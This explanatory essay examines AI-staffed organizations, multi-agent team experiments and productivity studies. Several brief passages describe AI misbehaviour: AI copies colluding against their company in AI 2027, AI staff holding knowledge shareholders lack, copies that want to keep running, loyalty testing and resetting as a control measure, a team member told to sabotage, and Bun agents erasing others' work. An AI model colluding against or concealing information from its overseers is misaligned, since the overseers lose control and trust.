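Better methods can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But production planning is a precise mathematical problem, and nobody knows whether general reasoning would improve as easily.

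AI systems could also make better members by having abilities that people lack. Bostrom notes that recognizing a chair takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. An AI system might have similar machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy. Sotala describes one proposal, a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as people perceive shapes. Such abilities could amount to quality superintelligence if they let a system have thoughts that no person can.

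According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, many AI researchers of ordinary ability might together design a better model, and the organization could then replace them with copies of that model.

### One large mind or many copies

Arbital contrasts a larger staff with one big brain, which could consider more things together. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at once. Suppose an aircraft design depends on twelve considerations and any two of them may conflict, which makes 66 pairs to check. If three engineers each keep four different considerations in mind, each can notice a conflict in six pairs, or 18 altogether. The other 48 pairs are split between two engineers, so one of them has to mention a consideration before anyone can notice the conflict. A mind with room for all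 twelve could check every pair directly.

Engineers use written lists and review meetings to catch conflicts between two parts, and these work well. They work less well when a problem comes from a combination of many choices, as the Apollo 1 fire did. A larger mind would be most useful for such problems, which people cannot easily divide among themselves.

A computer could be far larger than a brain and still work as one unit. Bostrom considers a system in which a signal can travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so a brain that meets this condition must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. A computer that sends signals at the speed of light could be about the size of a dwarf planet.

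A larger brain is not enough to make a mind more capable, as whales show. A larger mind would also have little advantage on Simon's nearly decomposable problems, because many copies of a smaller mind could solve them just as well.

### Copying skilled workers

The best-known account of an AI-staffed company is *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). Patel imagined Google with a million AI engineers who had the skill, judgment and tacit knowledge of its best human ones. He was 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

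Copying AI workers would protect a company from losing its experience as Lockheed did. Saved copies of the workers who made Fogbank could have kept making it without understanding the impurity it depended on, as long as their materials and equipment stayed the same.

A company could also afford to train an AI worker for much longer, because it would pay for the training only once, however many copies it ran. A billion dollars of training spread over 100,000 copies would cost $10,000 per copy. Patel thinks companies would copy whole teams too. A copied team would keep its routines and its members' knowledge of whom to ask, which an ordinary company loses when it breaks up a good team to start several new ones.

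Companies could change their headcount within minutes, which would remove one cause of Brooks's law, the time newcomers need for training. If the five programmers added to the late project in the earlier example had been copies of colleagues who already knew the project, all fifteen could have started at once. Even with a tenth of everyone's time going to coordination, they would have finished in 2.2 months instead of 3.1, and the manager could then have switched off the extra five. But copying would not remove the need to coordinate or speed up tasks that can't be divided.

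Once a single AI system reached genius level, a company with enough hardware could run 700,000 copies of it, matching the number of geniuses on Bostrom's imaginary MegaEarth. The copies would be less useful than 700,000 different geniuses, though, since they would all begin with the same knowledge and habits.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered a more radical use of copying that involves brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. An organization could save an emulation when it was most alert, make a copy for each short job and then delete the copy. For a longer job, it could let one copy learn the material, save that copy and divide the job among copies of the new version. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The gain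 might be smaller for AI systems that do not copy human brains because, as Sotala notes, their designers need not make them capable of boredom.

Shulman expected even more from experiments with training methods. An organization could train a million copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all and copy the best to make the next generation. Teachers cannot run this experiment on human pupils, because no two start out identical and a pupil harmed by a bad method cannot be restored to an earlier state.

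These methods require workers who accept their own deletion. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In the abstract of his Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

### Sharing and merging what copies learn

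Programs can share what they learn by exchanging files, whereas people take years to learn from one another. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI system that regularly synchronize their databases, so that each has everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Patel went further, describing a central AI he called "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It would send out specialized copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned. The copies would exchange internal states (the patterns of numbers inside a model as it works) instead of sentences. In principle, an AI mechanic could then pass on its whole impression of a faulty engine.

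However, a copy can have access to a record without having thought about it. If a million copies each write 300 words about an hour's work, a system that reads 10,000 words a second would need more than eight hours to read all 300 million words. Each copy could search the notes for what it needs, as employees search a company's files, but it would then use only a small part of what the others had learned. Patel's claim that a firm would give all its members' tacit knowledge "due consideration" therefore seems too optimistic.

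Merging skills is harder than sharing notes. Bostrom warned that systems can exchange memories directly only if they store them in a standard format. Copies of one model start with the same format, but they may drift apart as they learn different jobs. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this drift may leave no easy way to combine the copies into one mind that keeps everything they have learned. A model's skills depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and averaging two sets of weights that each work well can produce a set that doesn't. Hanson added that the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

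Patel expects his firm to keep specialists, and he suggests more selective ways to combine what they learn, such as written summaries or edits to particular weights. In a footnote, he wonders whether members should exchange internal states, since having to write a short message makes the sender work out what matters. His doubt fits the route-finding experiment, in which constant contact made the best answers rarer.

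### Members with the same goals

Division heads exaggerate how much money they need because their goals differ from head office's. Copies of a single AI might have no such reason to mislead one another. Bostrom calls a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan" and expects it to avoid the inefficiency that conflicting aims cause in human groups. Patel suggests that copies of one AI manager could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and follow a single plan.

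Identical values are not always compatible, however. Two copies that each want to keep running are in conflict if only one processor is available. As a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out, copies that all put the individual first would gain little from being alike. The members have to value the organization's success above their own.

The copies' values might also change with experience. Shulman's solution was to test a worker's loyalty thoroughly, save the worker in that state, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time. This would limit what the copies could learn on the job, unless the organization found a safe way to save their knowledge separately.

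Hanson doubted that shared values would help as much as Shulman expected. Members who want the same thing can still coordinate badly, and he thought that contracts, trade and property rights could provide most of the same benefits more easily. He also observed that members of teams and firms share values much more than citizens of nations do, which suggests that agreement becomes harder to maintain as groups grow. These points are a good reason to doubt that one set of copies would take over the world economy, but loyal organizations could still be somewhat larger than today's.

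States might gain the most from loyal copies, because they depend on so many officials. Shulman suggested that a government could staff its bureaucracy, army and police with copies of a single saved version, perhaps assigning a copy to watch each of the other residents. The government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to create a permanent dictatorship. Such officials would have less reason to falsify reports than Soviet factory managers did, but they could not settle disagreements among citizens.

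Copies may also share goals with one another but not with their owners. In *AI 2027*, the copies of OpenBrain's most advanced system cooperate against the company. Patel foresees a milder version of this problem, in which the AI staff know everything about the firm and its human shareholders know almost nothing.

### Shared mistakes and the cost of checking

Members that are more alike can share memories and goals more easily, but they also make the same mistakes more often. Averaging the judgments of similar members therefore adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one language model are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much either, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from three leading companies tend to err in the same direction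 on the same questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for members to check one another's work, a risk that *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes for similar agents. Suppose an AI engineer leaves 1,000 faults in its designs. An independent reviewer who misses 10 per cent of them would let 100 through. A copy of the engineer that misses 70 per cent, for the same reasons the engineer did, would let 700 through, and a second copy might catch few of those 700.

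People checking the AI's work would soon fall behind. If AI designers finish 50 plans a day and the company's one expert needs a day to check each plan, the company gets one checked plan a day, however many designers it adds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automated work will keep getting cheaper while checking gets more expensive, because results take time to appear and experts are scarce. It predicts that companies will respond by using unchecked work, so hidden risks will build up.

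How severe this bottleneck is depends on the work. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, and a company can often test software automatically, but corporate strategy has no such test. Patel accepts that even a very capable firm would need profits and losses to judge whether its plans were working. A mega-Sundar could simulate a thousand strategies in an afternoon, but it would have to wait for customers to respond before it knew whether the simulations were right.

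### A society of agents

A mega-Sundar is only one way to organize AI systems. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that advanced intelligence will be a society of many agents rather than one enormous mind. They expect billions of people to work with even more AI agents in groups that keep changing. An agent with a hard problem could split into copies, give each a different part and combine their results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same.

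The three authors, who work on a research team at Google, base this prediction partly on history. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding how the system affected the economy. Like Hillis, they mention corporations and states as collective agents that no member can fully control.

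This history shows that joining minds together is powerful, but it is weak evidence against the power of a single large mind. Skull size limited earlier minds, so people had little choice but to join together, and software does not have that limit.

Evans and colleagues also draw on their study of reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They found that these models simulate debates between different points of view, which they call a "society of thought", and that the debates help explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. If so, disagreement is useful for reasoning. But each debate took place within one model, so a single large mind might be able to supply its own variety of views without separate agents.

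The paper's practical advice applies whichever kind of mind prevails. It recommends that designers put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. A court can function whoever its members are because judges, lawyers and jurors have defined roles. The paper proposes similar roles for AI systems that check one another. For example, a labour department's AI system could examine a company's hiring program for discrimination. But if both use copies of the same model, the department's system may share the hiring program's bias and so overlook it.

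## What teams of AI agents have achieved so far

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI systems make the same mistakes, and whether a team of them can outperform one working alone. The teams usually consist of agents, which are language models that repeatedly take an action, such as running a web search, read the result and decide what to do next. The agents in a team send each other text, so they do not yet share thoughts directly in the way Patel imagined.

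A team may do well because it has many members or because each member is a good model. Few of the experiments vary team size and model quality separately.

### Adding more agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents, which search separately and report back. On the company's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answers by splitting up the work, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

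The comparison favours the team, because it did more work. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A team is still a practical way to use that many tokens, since one agent can only hold a limited amount of text at once.

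Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams more fairly by giving both the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

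| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Typed computer commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

*Team results are changes relative to the single agent's rate.*

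Across all the tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but the results varied greatly. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read the news, another could read company filings and a third could study operations before a coordinator combined their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team used three agents but needed only the one that did the crafting. Of the other two, one was given the recipe and the other was told to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

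Amdahl's law predicts no gain from extra workers on a purely serial task. The teams of AI agents that Kim and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent on serial tasks, because messages between agents used up part of a fixed budget that the single agent could use on the problem.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams of agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that could catch mistakes before combining the results. Their results for software faults and typed commands are less certain than the others because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

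The best size for a team may be quite small. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built applications, and teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Larger teams used more tokens per agent because of coordination. Token use does not measure the quality of the applications, so this result does not show that a larger team would build a worse one.

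### Better models or more agents

On the limited evidence available, improving the model often helps more than enlarging the team. Anthropic found that performance improved more when it replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 than when it doubled the older model's token budget. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more capable models did better under every team structure, but adding agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

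Better models can remove the reason for having a team. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. A perfect team could solve two and a half times as many problems as an agent that solves 40 per cent of them, but only a quarter more than an agent that solves 80 per cent, and the team would still have to spend effort on coordination. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents probably pass the 45 per cent mark on many more tasks.

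Large teams are still useful when there is too much work for one agent to finish in time. A better agent may no longer need help with one company's accounts, but a bank that wants to examine ten thousand companies by tomorrow will still need many agents.

### AI teams and their best members

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared AI teams with their best members. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and the researchers compared the team's ranking with one from the US Coast Guard. An item that the Coast Guard ranked first and the team ranked third added 2 to the team's error.

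One agent on each team received the Coast Guard's reasoning beforehand. The teams' error was 56 per cent larger than that agent's error working alone, and 59 per cent larger even when the other agents were told which one was the expert. Earlier studies cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts suggest that the agents failed to do so because they tried to compromise. In a similar exercise about a crash on the Moon, the expert explained that a heater was of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors in the Moon exercise, and teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four. However, compromise also meant that a member instructed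 to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

These exercises used small models that are now out of date, so Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of 100 questions.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
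| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their experts by up to 41.1 per cent. That figure compares the team's 28 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with the 47.5 per cent in the last column, which a team could reach only if it knew which member to believe on every question. No single model comes close to that score. The teams trailed the best single model by at most 2 points on four of the tests, a gap that could easily be chance, and by 10.5 points in mathematics.

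The fairer conclusion is that discussion added nothing to what the best model could do alone. Michaelsen's student teams, by contrast, nearly always scored higher than their best member. The AI teams beat the best model on four of the five tests when the researchers told them which member had the most expertise on each question, but a real organization would rarely get such precise advice.

### Human process losses in AI teams

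Teams of AI agents suffer several of the same process losses as human groups. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of seven agent systems into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42 per cent of failures came from poor specifications, such as ambiguous instructions or roles, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from inadequate checking.

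Anthropic's engineers ran into the first two problems with their research system. An early version created 50 subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent gave the vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers improved the system by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries, much as Apollo's managers wrote a specification for each part of a spacecraft.

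Agents can also give in to a majority or trust another agent's work too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which the minority abandoned its view after the other agents criticized it. In another team, where each agent passed its work to the next, later agents gave a confident probability without checking the quality of the evidence they had received. These are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

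*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone will not solve these problems, since even organizations of capable people can fail if they are badly structured. This seems right for duplicated work, which can happen even when the workers are capable. It is less convincing for misread instructions, because a better model should understand more of them or ask for clarification.

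Teams of AI agents need not suffer some of the losses that human teams do. For example, agents can all write at the same time, so none has to wait to speak.

### Shared errors

Choosing the best models for a team can make its members' mistakes more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared the same design. A company that builds a review panel from the three best models may therefore get less independent judgment than it expects.

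The effect can be large in reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* group of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only about 46 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms.

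The AI reviewers were still useful, as about 82 per cent of the points that only they raised were correct. An AI reviewer and a human one overlapped only 5.1 per cent of the time, so replacing one member of a human panel with an AI system left the panel almost as varied as before. Lack of variety becomes a problem when all the reviewers are AI systems.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated a large program into another programming language in 11 days in May 2026. The program, Bun, runs code written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes. He supervised the agents as they moved all 535,496 lines to Rust, whose compiler rejects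 many such mistakes. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used one of its models before its public release, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

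The first attempt at the full job failed within minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation then took about two days. None of it would run until agents had spent another 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors. Most of the remaining time went on getting the code to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million separate checks.

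Sumner ran about 50 of these automated workflows, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the agents finished about 33 times sooner. That is a larger speedup than the elevenfold one for Covid-19 vaccines, but far short of Bostrom's several orders of magnitude. Nobody tested the estimate by having engineers do the same job.

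The task was also unusually well suited to AI agents. People could divide it into files, use the old program as the specification for each file, and check the result with the tests. The agents only had to translate a design that Sumner and his colleagues had worked out over several years.

Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, every version of the Zig program ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust removes such checks and their contents from the version that users receive. Neither the tests nor two reviewing agents caught the fault. The agents may have missed it because they used the same model as the translator, though a human reviewer could easily have missed it too.

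The new version works well enough for Anthropic to use in Claude Code, its programming tool and one of its main products. Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched the installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, including parts of Bun.

Running 64 agents at once clearly saved time on a job with 1,448 files. But Sumner did not repeat the project with an older model or a smaller team, so it is unclear from his account how much of the speed came from the number of agents and how much from a better model.

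### From writing code to releasing it

Ordinary companies have seen much smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

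The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The extra pull requests were larger than before, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. But most of the gain was in newer parts of the company's software, and the oldest parts barely benefited.

Human review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review had not yet caused visible harm. Because the company paid for unlimited AI use, He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than to an average. Developers chose when to start using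 AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier who had not yet adopted the same tools. The gains from the tools shrank at each successive stage of the production process.

| Measure of output | With all three generations of AI tools (1 = without) |
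|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly extra code substitutes for human work such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If code and human work matter equally at some stage, and *c* and *h* are their amounts relative to the starting level, this estimate gives

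output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work stays the same, doubling the code raises output by about 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit.

Demirer and colleagues found that developers had added new programs to several large app stores faster since mid-2025, but total use of new programs in their first three months had not risen. Either many of the additional programs were poor or customers need longer to find the good ones.

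These two studies concern people who use AI, so they do not show how fast an organization staffed by AI would be. No person could have read a million new lines in 11 days, so Sumner avoided the bottleneck by letting agents review every line and relying on the tests.

### Research and mathematics

Research requires original insight, and there is often no ready-made test for it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two AI papers that had not been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors then graded the work.

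The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and graders may favour their own way of answering a question. Still, even with six days of computing, the agents failed at the step where critics of Hillis think extra members help organizations least.

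Mathematics looks more promising, partly because a computer can check some of the results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. For these, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result matters. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had little time to examine them.

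If most of the proofs are correct, they will be strong evidence of throughput, since few mathematicians write 722 papers in a lifetime. But the number of manuscripts is not evidence of quality superintelligence, and it does not show whether several agents working together did better than one would have.

### AI at work in whole organizations

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to make the ratings. A larger share of the work does not necessarily mean more discoveries, just as more code has not led to a proportional increase in releases.

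An earlier experiment, in 2025, tested whether AI could run a business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

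In a second trial, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added another agent as its chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic made all these changes together, so the result cannot show which helped most. But the chief executive probably contributed little, because it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.
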